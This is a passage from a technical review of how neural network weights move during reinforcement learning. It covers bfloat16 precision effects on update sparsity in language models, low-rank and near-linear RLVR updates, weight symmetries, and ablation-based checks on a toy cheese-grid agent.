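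Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights change mainly because the model learns from text much like its own. In one model fine-tuned on its own correct answers, without reinforcement learning, 91% of the weights stayed unchanged, compared with only about 7% in models trained on preferences between answers unlike their own. But some of these models are public and their exact training settings are unknown, so different learning rates could also explain the contrast.

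### What number precision explains

Most of these models compute with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) estimate, as a rule of thumb, that an update has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bfloat16 value. For example, a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008, which takes about 26 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction.

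Training programs usually also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of bfloat16 weights stayed the same at each training step, although about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient. Most of the unchanged weights were therefore still receiving a training signal.

The clearest test comes from Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, who examined the same updates to a 30-billion-parameter model in several number formats:

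| Format | Weights that changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16-bit, with finer spacing than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

Most of the apparent sparsity is due to the numerical precision used in training. Two of the papers also cite *RL's Razor* (2025) for the finding that sparsity mostly or entirely disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

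If a program keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights, rounding erases small updates that the copy would have preserved. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) examines this problem in models that control robots and compares the effect to lowering the learning rate. Anyone recording a weight trajectory should therefore save the 32-bit copy if there is one.

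*The Ladder in Chaos* also reports that many parameters in its small agents accumulated little change, which may be a milder version of the pattern in language models. The figures for language models, however, compare only a weight's first and last values and depend heavily on rounding. A fair comparison would use 32-bit weights and the same relative threshold for both kinds of network.

### Avoiding the main directions of the weights

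Limited numerical precision explains why few weights visibly change, but it may not explain which ones do. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test suited to bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. They also compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. When they compared pairs of runs in one block of the network, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

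They conclude that the pretrained model steers updates toward particular weights. But rounding alone could produce much of this overlap, because an update is more likely to visibly change a small weight than a large one. Suppose half the weights are small, with an 80% chance of visibly changing, and half are large, with a 20% chance. Two unrelated runs would then have an overlap of 52%, while treating all weights alike would predict 33%.

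Zhu and colleagues also found that the updates tended to avoid "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix built from its leading singular directions. Rounding may contribute too, since these weights are often large. When the researchers rotated some layers without changing what the network computed, the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers. They take this as evidence that the pretrained structure guides the updates, but rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small.

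Their training experiments are more convincing. The model learned poorly when they updated only the principal weights, but the run closely matched ordinary training when they instead updated the non-principal weights and the smallest weights, which together make up about 70% of the total.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, measured the direction of each update instead of counting changed weights. On average, 93.8% of the squared size of the updates to one model, and 97.7% to another, lay outside the leading directions of the pretrained matrices. These percentages alone don't show that training avoids the leading directions, because a random update would also lie mostly outside them. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a random update would have 93.8% of its squared size outside the leading 128 directions on each side, and 99.6% outside the leading eight.

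Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap expected by chance. The remaining overlap occasionally spiked, and accuracy often fell afterward. To test whether the overlap was harmful, they enlarged one update's component along the leading directions while keeping the update's total size fixed. Accuracy fell as that component grew, but fell much less when they made an equivalent change along random directions.

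This doesn't necessarily contradict Schneider and colleagues' finding that small agents' gradients lie mostly in steep directions. The leading directions of a weight matrix are only a stand-in for steep directions, which Zhu and colleagues thought would take too much computation to measure in language models. Gradients and accumulated movement can also point in different directions, as in the ravine example. The experiments with restricted updates are consistent with this explanation, but they don't establish that language models and small agents have the same kind of loss surface.

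### Low rank and nearly straight paths

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reported an even simpler pattern. They subtracted each weight matrix before training from the same matrix afterwards and applied SVD to the difference. This finds structure among the rows and columns of one matrix, whereas temporal SVD finds structure across checkpoints. They then kept only the leading component of each difference, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the original model. The resulting models reached, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance.

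This figure is a ratio of scores, not a share of the improvement. If a model scores 73.9 before reinforcement learning and 88.5 afterwards, the original model with no update already reaches 84%.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the leading 1% of directions contained 78% to 89% of the size of the change, depending on the model, and that keeping 10% of the directions recovered over 95% of performance. These findings are compatible because ordinary rank counts every direction with any change, however small.

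The remaining components may still matter for behaviour that reasoning tests don't measure. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept only the enlarged leading component in a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, and its score on a safety test fell from 77.4 to 73.2. They conclude that the other components preserve abilities such as safety. But the original instruction-tuned model had scored 78.3, so removing the other components did not simply undo what training had added. Enlarging the leading component may itself have caused some of the drop.

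The 2025 paper also reports that the leading component changes linearly, with an average *R*² (the share of variation that a fitted line explains) of 0.914. The fit used thousands of coordinates to predict accuracy at a limited number of checkpoints. With this method, even unrelated random points in a space that large would give an *R*² close to 1. Predicting later checkpoints is a better test, and the average error in those predictions was under 5%.

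Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, used a method closer to the one used on small agents. They subtracted the starting weights from every checkpoint and applied temporal SVD to each weight matrix. For most matrices, position along the first direction changed almost linearly with time, with an *R*² above 0.98. However, a long random walk would give an *R*² of about 0.96 in this analysis, so the linearity alone is weak evidence of a consistent drift.

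Their forecasts are much better evidence. They fitted a line to the first 15% or 20% of training and extended it to predict later weights:

| Model | Score before training | After 500 steps | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 |

A random walk would not keep improving when extended this way. Still, much of the improvement came early. For the smallest model, the forecast for step 100, only 25 steps beyond the observed period, already scored 67.8. A line through two checkpoints, without SVD, also scored 70.4, 82.8 and 87.2 on the three models, so most of the success comes from the steady drift rather than from reducing the path to one direction.

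These forecasts cover far more of training than Tang's forecasts for small control agents. They also need no further training, unlike the boosting in *The Ladder in Chaos*.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a line to each weight's path during reinforcement learning. More than 70% of the weights had an *R*² above 0.7. In supervised fine-tuning, the *R*² values centred around 0.4, close to the average for a single weight on a random walk. The paths stayed nearly linear when the researchers replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, used a learning rate of 0.00001, or skipped supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

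Wang and colleagues argue that noisy rewards make the paths straight. They suggest that noise hides rare patterns, so the average update keeps reinforcing the patterns most common in successful answers. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since small agents also learn from noisy gradients and some of their paths closely resemble random walks. The mathematical argument also relies on the weights staying near their starting values, which is more plausible for a pretrained model than for an agent learning from scratch.

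### Similar distances, different performance

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's starting point matters for reinforcement learning. They gave some models "mid-training", an extra training stage on about 27 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that included mathematics, code and science. They then tracked reinforcement learning from step 20 to step 960 in two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, with and without mid-training.

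Most of the change in the weights happened in the first 200 to 400 steps. In Nemotron-H's attention layers, the distance from the starting weights had reached 80% of its final value by step 400. Steady movement in a straight line would have reached 42% by then, and a random walk about 65%. The weights therefore covered more of their final distance early on than they would have in a random walk, although a falling learning rate could have caused this. This pattern is also hard to reconcile with the linear growth that Wei and colleagues found, though they studied different models and shorter runs.

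The share of weights that had changed by at least 1% grew gradually, from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5% or 6% at step 960. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the set of weights changed by training is not fixed at the start. But the share would also grow if all the weights were moving from the start, because slower ones take longer to reach the 1% threshold.

Small agents do not clearly show this front-loading. On the cheese grid, the norm of the weights rose steadily, and the mouse could change strategy well into training. An agent that has to discover a new strategy may change in important ways late in training, while a language model may quickly strengthen something it can already do.

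The most informative comparison is between models that started reinforcement learning with and without mid-training. Their final distances differed by less than 20%, and their shares of changed weights by no more than one percentage point, but their performance was very different. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning raised the average over six reasoning tests from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Reinforcement learning without mid-training was much less effective on most models and left scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, near zero.

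The size and sparsity of the weight changes therefore did not explain performance. Similar distances are unsurprising if the researchers used Adam with the same learning rate, because Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size. The weights may also have moved similar distances in different directions.

Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite on two data mixtures, one with science and one without. The weights changed by almost the same amount in both cases, 17.5% and 17.7% of the original weight norm, but in directions 59 degrees apart. After reinforcement learning, the model mid-trained with science data scored 52.9 on a science test, compared with 35.5 for the other.

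### Where the comparison with small agents fails

Reinforcement learning moved mid-trained Granite by only about 0.03% of its weight norm, while the TD3 agents' detour ratios best matched a random walk that travelled seven times the length of its starting weights. A language model's path may look straight simply because training moves the weights so little. Such small changes also make it essential to subtract the starting weights before applying temporal SVD.

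A small agent has to learn to process its observations, while a language model may only need to use its existing abilities more often. The papers on language models mostly relate weight changes to test scores, and none follows a change of strategy as closely as the cheese-grid experiments do. Similar weight trajectories would therefore not show that small agents and language models learn in similar ways.

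A small experiment could separate the effect of pretraining from that of model size. Researchers could train the mouse to imitate recorded routes to the corner, then use reinforcement learning with a very small learning rate to teach it to find the cheese elsewhere. They could save the weights in both 32-bit and bfloat16 formats and compare the path of the weights with that of a mouse trained from random weights. If only the pretrained mouse's weights followed a short, nearly straight path, the starting point and small steps would explain that pattern without requiring a large model.

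## What parameters alone cannot establish

A checkpoint fully determines what an agent's network would do in any situation, and anyone can load and run it to find out. It is much harder to draw conclusions directly from the weights, for example from the distance between two checkpoints, the size of a weight or the shape of a weight trajectory.

### Different weights, same policy

A tiny network with two hidden ReLU units can push a cart by the same amount as its pole leans, *x*. If the first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 and the second unit's are both −1, the output is ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which equals *x*.

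Listed in order, the four weights are (1, 1, −1, −1). Swapping the two units gives (−1, −1, 1, 1), which produces the same output. But the cosine similarity between the two lists is −1, so they are as far apart as two weight vectors with that norm can be. At the midpoint, all the weights are zero and the network never pushes. A shared PCA plot could therefore put two identical policies at opposite ends, with a useless policy halfway between them.

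The effect is usually less extreme in bigger networks. A random reordering of the CartPole network's 16 hidden units leaves one unit in place on average. If the units' weights are unrelated to each other and centre on zero, the reordered copy has a cosine similarity of about 1/16 with the original. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that the channels of convolutional networks and the attention heads of transformers have similar symmetries.

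Networks with ReLU units also have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) writes the resulting change of weights as

$$w_{\text{in}} \leftarrow \alpha\, w_{\text{in}}, \qquad b \leftarrow \alpha\, b, \qquad w_{\text{out}} \leftarrow \frac{1}{\alpha}\, w_{\text{out}}$$

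for any positive α. Here is an example with α = 2, for a unit that reads two numbers and affects the scores of two actions. The situation is (2, 1):

| | Incoming weights and bias | Unit's output | Outgoing weights | Effect on the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3, −0.4, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5, −0.5 | +0.15, −0.15 |
| Rescaled | 0.6, −0.8, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25, −0.25 | +0.15, −0.15 |

The rescaled unit has the same effect as the original in every other situation, although it lies 0.62 away in weight space. With α = 100, the distance would be about 50, and the policy would still not change. Lowering the original unit's bias from 0.1 to −0.3 is a smaller move of 0.4, but it switches the unit off in this situation.

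According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), reordering units preserves a network's output for any type of unit, but rescaling does not for tanh and sigmoid units. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

Both symmetries mostly distort comparisons between runs. Within a run, the weights move in small steps, so the hidden units do not suddenly swap places. Plain REINFORCE also limits rescaling because, with small steps, it nearly preserves the sum of a ReLU unit's squared incoming weights and squared bias minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Adam does not preserve this difference. The difference is −0.24 for the original unit and 0.915 for the rescaled one, so training with plain REINFORCE would not drift from one to the other.

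### Comparing runs despite the redundancy

The usual remedy for reordering is to align the networks before comparing them. *DeepWeightFlow* describes Git Re-Basin, which reorders one network's hidden units to maximize the dot product between its weights and those of a reference network. In the two-unit example, undoing the swap raises the dot product from −4 to 4. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) cites work in which reordering brought independently trained networks into the same low-loss region, so that a straight path could connect them.

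For whole trajectories, it makes sense to choose one reordering per run, perhaps from the final checkpoint, and apply it to every checkpoint. Aligning each checkpoint separately could create jumps in the path that never happened in training.

A researcher can remove differences in scale by rescaling the vector of each ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias to length 1 and multiplying the unit's outgoing weights by the vector's original length. Both versions of the unit in the table then have outgoing weights of 0.255 and −0.255. The method works badly for nearly inactive units because it scales up their tiny, mostly random weights to the same length as those of other units.

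Alignment also assumes that the units of two networks correspond one to one. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several changes that break this correspondence without affecting the output, such as adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Weights that affect the output only for input patterns missing from the data can also take any values. For example, a fully connected network that took the cheese grid as input would have weights for a mouse inside the outer wall, where the mouse never is.

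The alternative is to use measures that don't depend on how the weights represent the policy. The simplest is the action probabilities on a fixed set of situations. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) normalises the weights and then compares activation regions, the sets of inputs for which particular units are on. In theory, the LLC is also unaffected by reordering and rescaling, because stretching some of the axes doesn't change how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases. Estimates of the LLC from noisy sampling can still change, since the same amount of noise disturbs small weights more than large ones.

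Discarding all the redundancy loses information, because weights that don't affect the present policy can affect what the agent learns next. Suppose a plain gradient step with a small learning rate raises the score of the first action in the table. The score rises by 1.59 times the learning rate with the original unit, but by only 0.735 times the learning rate with the rescaled one. Rescaling also multiplies the curvature of the return by four along the outgoing weights and divides it by four along the incoming ones, so the steep directions that Schneider and colleagues measured depend on how the weights are scaled as well as on the policy.

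*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) studies this more generally in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. It separates "loss-visible" features of the weights, which fully determine the network's output, from "loss-invisible" ones, which affect only later learning. The invisible features can store traces of past training, more readily in nonlinear networks than in linear ones. Researchers should therefore remove the invisible features when comparing strategies but keep them when predicting further learning.

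### Different policies, same return

On the open cheese grid, a mouse that starts five rows below and five columns to the right of the cheese has 252 shortest routes. With a discount factor of 0.98, each gives a return of 0.834. One mouse might always go up first, another might always go left first, and a third might mix the two at random. These mice can't be told apart by their returns, but adding an inner wall across one of the routes could reveal the difference.

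Two policies can also behave identically while differing in situations that never come up. If the mouse always starts from that cell and goes up first, it visits only ten cells before it reaches the cheese. Its policy in the other 110 open cells could be anything. Varying the starting position removes most of this freedom on such a small grid, but in larger environments an agent never sees most of the possible situations.

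The learning curve contains more information than the final return. *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the exact loss curve of a quadratic network reveals both what the network is learning and where it started, except that rotating both together leaves the curve unchanged. The proof requires a perfectly measured curve, and the paper does not provide a stable method of estimation. Even a small remaining ambiguity can matter, since Geodesic's mirror-image runs had equal curves but behaved differently in new situations.

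Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, tried to measure how much smaller the space of behaviours is than the space of weights. They generated up to 100,000 random policy networks for a control task, without any rewards, and kept those whose actions differed most from those of similar policies. Then they trained an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Its input was the full list of a policy's weights, but its training penalised differences in actions:

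$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl\lVert \pi_{\theta_i}(s_j) - \pi_{\hat\theta_i}(s_j)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here θᵢ is the vector of original weights for policy *i*, θ̂ᵢ is its reconstruction, and the *s*ⱼ are sampled states. The reconstructed weights can differ completely from the originals as long as they produce the same actions, so the autoencoder doesn't have to preserve the weights' order or scale.

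The most extreme compression reduced 121,801 parameters to a single number. Tenedini and colleagues tested the rebuilt policies on several goals in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The table shows the rebuilt policies' performance as a share of the original collection's, for collections of 50,000 generated policies:

| Network size | Reach the top, 1 number | Reach the top, 3 numbers | Go fast, 1 number | Go fast, 3 numbers | Stay high, 1 number | Stay high, 3 numbers |
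|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 parameters | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| About 1,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| About 100,000 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The largest networks did not need more numbers than the small ones. This supports Tenedini and colleagues' hypothesis that the range of behaviours depends mainly on the environment, although they also found that larger networks produced more complicated maps of behaviour. Few policies in the collection were good at staying high, so recovery of that behaviour was poor.

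These scores compare returns, so a compressed code could score well and still lose one of two strategies that earn the same return. The training error is more sensitive, but it depends on which situations the researchers sample, and it counts differences in action that have no consequences. In the top-left corner of the cheese grid, for example, pushing up and pushing left both leave the mouse where it is. A follow-up, *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026), compares policies by the states they visit, so it would treat these two actions as equivalent.

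A researcher could plot an agent's training as a path through a space of behaviours, but the plot would not show any internal change that leaves behaviour the same.

The weights also don't specify the environment, and whether a policy is good depends on both. Weights that send the mouse to the corner have zero regret if the cheese is always there, but not if it often appears elsewhere. Someone who had only the weights could work out that the mouse goes to the corner, but not whether its designers wanted this.

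### Large weights that hardly matter

The assumption that an agent's largest weights reveal its strategy may be wrong. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested a similar assumption at the AI company Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and multiplied its weight matrices together to calculate about 331 million "virtual weights". Each virtual weight describes the direct effect of one component on another, such as how much one input token raises the score of a possible next token.

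They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. They estimate effectiveness as

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\bigr]$$

where *a* lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible outputs, *p* gives the output probabilities, and the average is over inputs *x*.

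The formula shows why a weight's size can be misleading. Suppose a weight in the mouse's network adds 1 to the score for "down". If "down" has a probability of 50%, the weight's effectiveness is 0.125. If "down" has a probability of 0.1%, its effectiveness is about 0.0005, or 250 times less. The weight is the same size in both cases, but in the second the mouse will hardly ever go down, with or without it.

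In the language model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions". That token never followed "IN" in the training text, so the weight could only make predictions worse. It was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweighed its effect. Turner and colleagues call such a weight an interference weight. These weights arise because the model has to represent many connections with far fewer parameters, so adjusting one connection disturbs others.

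Large weights can also cancel out. For one component that responded to line breaks in computer code, the largest positive weights came from position in the text. Position also affected the component through attention, and the two effects added up to a nearly constant amount. Negative weights from other kinds of blank space determined when the component responded, although the largest positive weights suggested that position did.

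Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 1%. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. In a sample from across the model, the most effective weights were all helpful, but the moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights. For a component that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights were also among the most helpful, so large weights aren't always misleading.

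Filtering did not make the model easy to understand. Nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, so filtering would leave more helpful weights than the original model has parameters. Virtual weights are also products of stored weights, so removing one doesn't correspond to any simple edit of the model.

For a policy network, the corresponding measurements would be a weight's effect on action probabilities and its effect on return. These could differ more than the corresponding measurements do in a language model. A weight that makes the mouse go up first instead of left first may change many probabilities without changing the return. On the cheese grid, both effects can be calculated exactly for every stored weight. Loss change allocation instead attributes changes in loss to a weight's updates during training, rather than to its final value.

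### What a path reveals about the learning rule

Neuroscientists have a related problem because they can record some of the changes in a brain as it learns but don't know the learning rule that produces them. Researchers have used artificial networks, whose learning rules are known, to test which recordings could reveal the rule.

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, simulated experiments in which a monkey moves a cursor with signals from its brain. They trained a recurrent network to do this, changed how its activity moved the cursor, and had identical copies relearn the task by supervised learning or by a reinforcement rule closely related to REINFORCE. The supervised rule relied on an imperfect internal model, *M*, of how activity moves the cursor. The reinforcement rule added noise to the activity and strengthened whatever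 noise led to more reward. Roughly, the two rules change the weights in these average directions:

$$\text{supervised: } M\,\varepsilon\,h^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement: } W^{\top}\varepsilon\,h^{\top}$$

Here ε is the cursor error, *h* is the network's activity and *W* is the true mapping from activity to cursor movement.

In the supervised network, updates from single trials closely matched the predicted direction. In the reinforcement network, single updates were spread over many principal components, and only their average over many trials correlated with the prediction. This agrees with the poor gradient estimates that Ilyas and colleagues found in PPO.

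Averaging many updates can recover a weak signal. If each update has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true direction and the noise is independent between updates, the average of 100 updates has a similarity of 0.71 and the average of 1,000 has 0.95. The true direction also has to stay roughly the same throughout, which is doubtful if the agent changes strategy.

In their main test, Portes and colleagues used changes in activity, since weights are hard to measure in a brain. The test usually identified the correct learning rule, but not when the internal model was nearly accurate, because both rules then predict the same changes. It also failed for reinforcement learning when strong feedback from the cursor dominated the network's activity.

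Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, took a statistical approach. They trained 1,056 networks on image and sound tasks using four learning rules and recorded summary statistics of each layer throughout training, such as the median weight and the overall level of activity. Besides Adam and gradient descent with momentum, they used two rules that send error signals back through separate weights: feedback alignment, in which those weights are random, and information alignment, in which they are learned. Classifiers then had to identify the rule from the statistics, with these success rates:

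| Learning rule | Linear classifier | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 41.9% | 99.5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 48.5% | 99.8% |
| Information alignment | 77.3% | 99.4% |
| Feedback alignment | 53.0% | 99.9% |

The random forest was almost perfect, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each layer seems to have counted as a separate example, so layers of the same network may have appeared in both the training and the test data, which would make the task easier. But accuracy was not much lower on network designs the classifier had never seen. It dropped more when the classifier had to generalise from large networks to small ones trained on a different task.

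Weights were useful mainly when they were measured precisely. In a test with two of the rules, where chance accuracy was 50%, Nayebi and colleagues added strong noise and sampled only a tiny fraction of the units. Accuracy fell to 52% with weights but stayed at 82% with activity. This limitation matters less for artificial agents, whose weights can be recorded exactly.

In the published NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer regretted that the study compared variants of supervised learning and did not test whether the method could tell supervised from reinforcement learning. Another suspected that the classifiers might be detecting how well each network performed. Nayebi and colleagues replied in the final paper by showing that classifiers easily separated momentum from information alignment in networks with similar accuracy.

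In *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026), different learning rules produced quite dissimilar weight trajectories from the same 60 training patterns. Anyone who trains an agent already knows its learning rule, so this result is mostly useful as a warning that trajectories can differ for reasons other than strategy. If corner-seeking mice had trained with Adam and cheese-seeking mice with plain gradient descent, a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by recognising the optimiser. To show that a feature of the trajectory reflects strategy, a researcher has to keep the learning rule and its settings the same for both groups.

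### Checks that turn a pattern into evidence

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in weight space along which the mouse's network moves as it enters the cheese phase, and suspects that this movement makes the mouse follow the cheese. The direction alone shows only that the weights changed at the right time.

The most direct test is ablation, or removing the suspected cause. The researcher moves the weights back along that direction to where they were before the transition. If the hypothesis is right, the mouse should take the shortest path to the corner again. A drop in return would be much weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage lower the return. As a control, the researcher can move the weights along random directions far enough to cause the same drop and check whether the mouse also goes to the corner. The reverse test is to add the original movement to a checkpoint from before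 the transition and see whether the mouse starts to follow the cheese.

A negative result from removing a unit is hard to interpret. If two units are identical, removing one only halves their combined effect, which may not change any of the mouse's moves, even though removing both might change many.

To find out which experience produced the behaviour, the researcher can repeat the training from an earlier checkpoint without certain episodes or updates. After the first changed update, the mouse has a slightly different policy and plays different episodes, so the new run differs from the old one in more than the missing updates. Control runs should therefore leave out the same number of randomly chosen episodes with similar returns. The near-miss experiment on the cheese grid used a related design with mirror-image starts.

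Another option is to replay the recorded episodes in their original order and skip the suspected ones. This keeps the rest of the data the same, but the replayed agent's policy increasingly differs from the one that generated the episodes, so their gradients need the probability-ratio correction. Subtracting the suspected episodes' recorded updates from the final weights takes much less computation but is less informative, because every later update was calculated from weights that included them.

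New test situations can separate strategies that look the same in training. They work best if the researcher writes down each hypothesis's predictions first. A mouse that follows the cheese should change course if the cheese moves during the episode, while one that heads for the corner should not. An agent can also fail just because the situation is unfamiliar. A useful control is an equally unfamiliar change that shouldn't affect its behavior under either hypothesis, such as an extra wall far from the mouse's route.

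All of this has to be repeated with several random seeds. If a pattern appears in three out of three runs, the 95% lower confidence limit for how often it occurs is only 37%. With ten out of ten, the limit is 74%. Extra checkpoints from one run don't help, because they share the same starting weights and history. For returns, Todorov and Sabatelli set a reasonable standard by running ten seeds per setting and reporting the average of the middle half of the results with a 95% confidence interval.

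The researcher should search for a direction separately in each seed's run, then test it with the same ablation and the same prediction about the mouse's route. The directions shouldn't be expected to match, because a different ordering of the units would be enough to make them look unrelated. Some real patterns will also be absent from some runs, since the directions that the cheese-grid networks favoured depended on their starting weights. When that happens, the share of runs in which the ablation has the predicted effect is more informative than an average over all runs.
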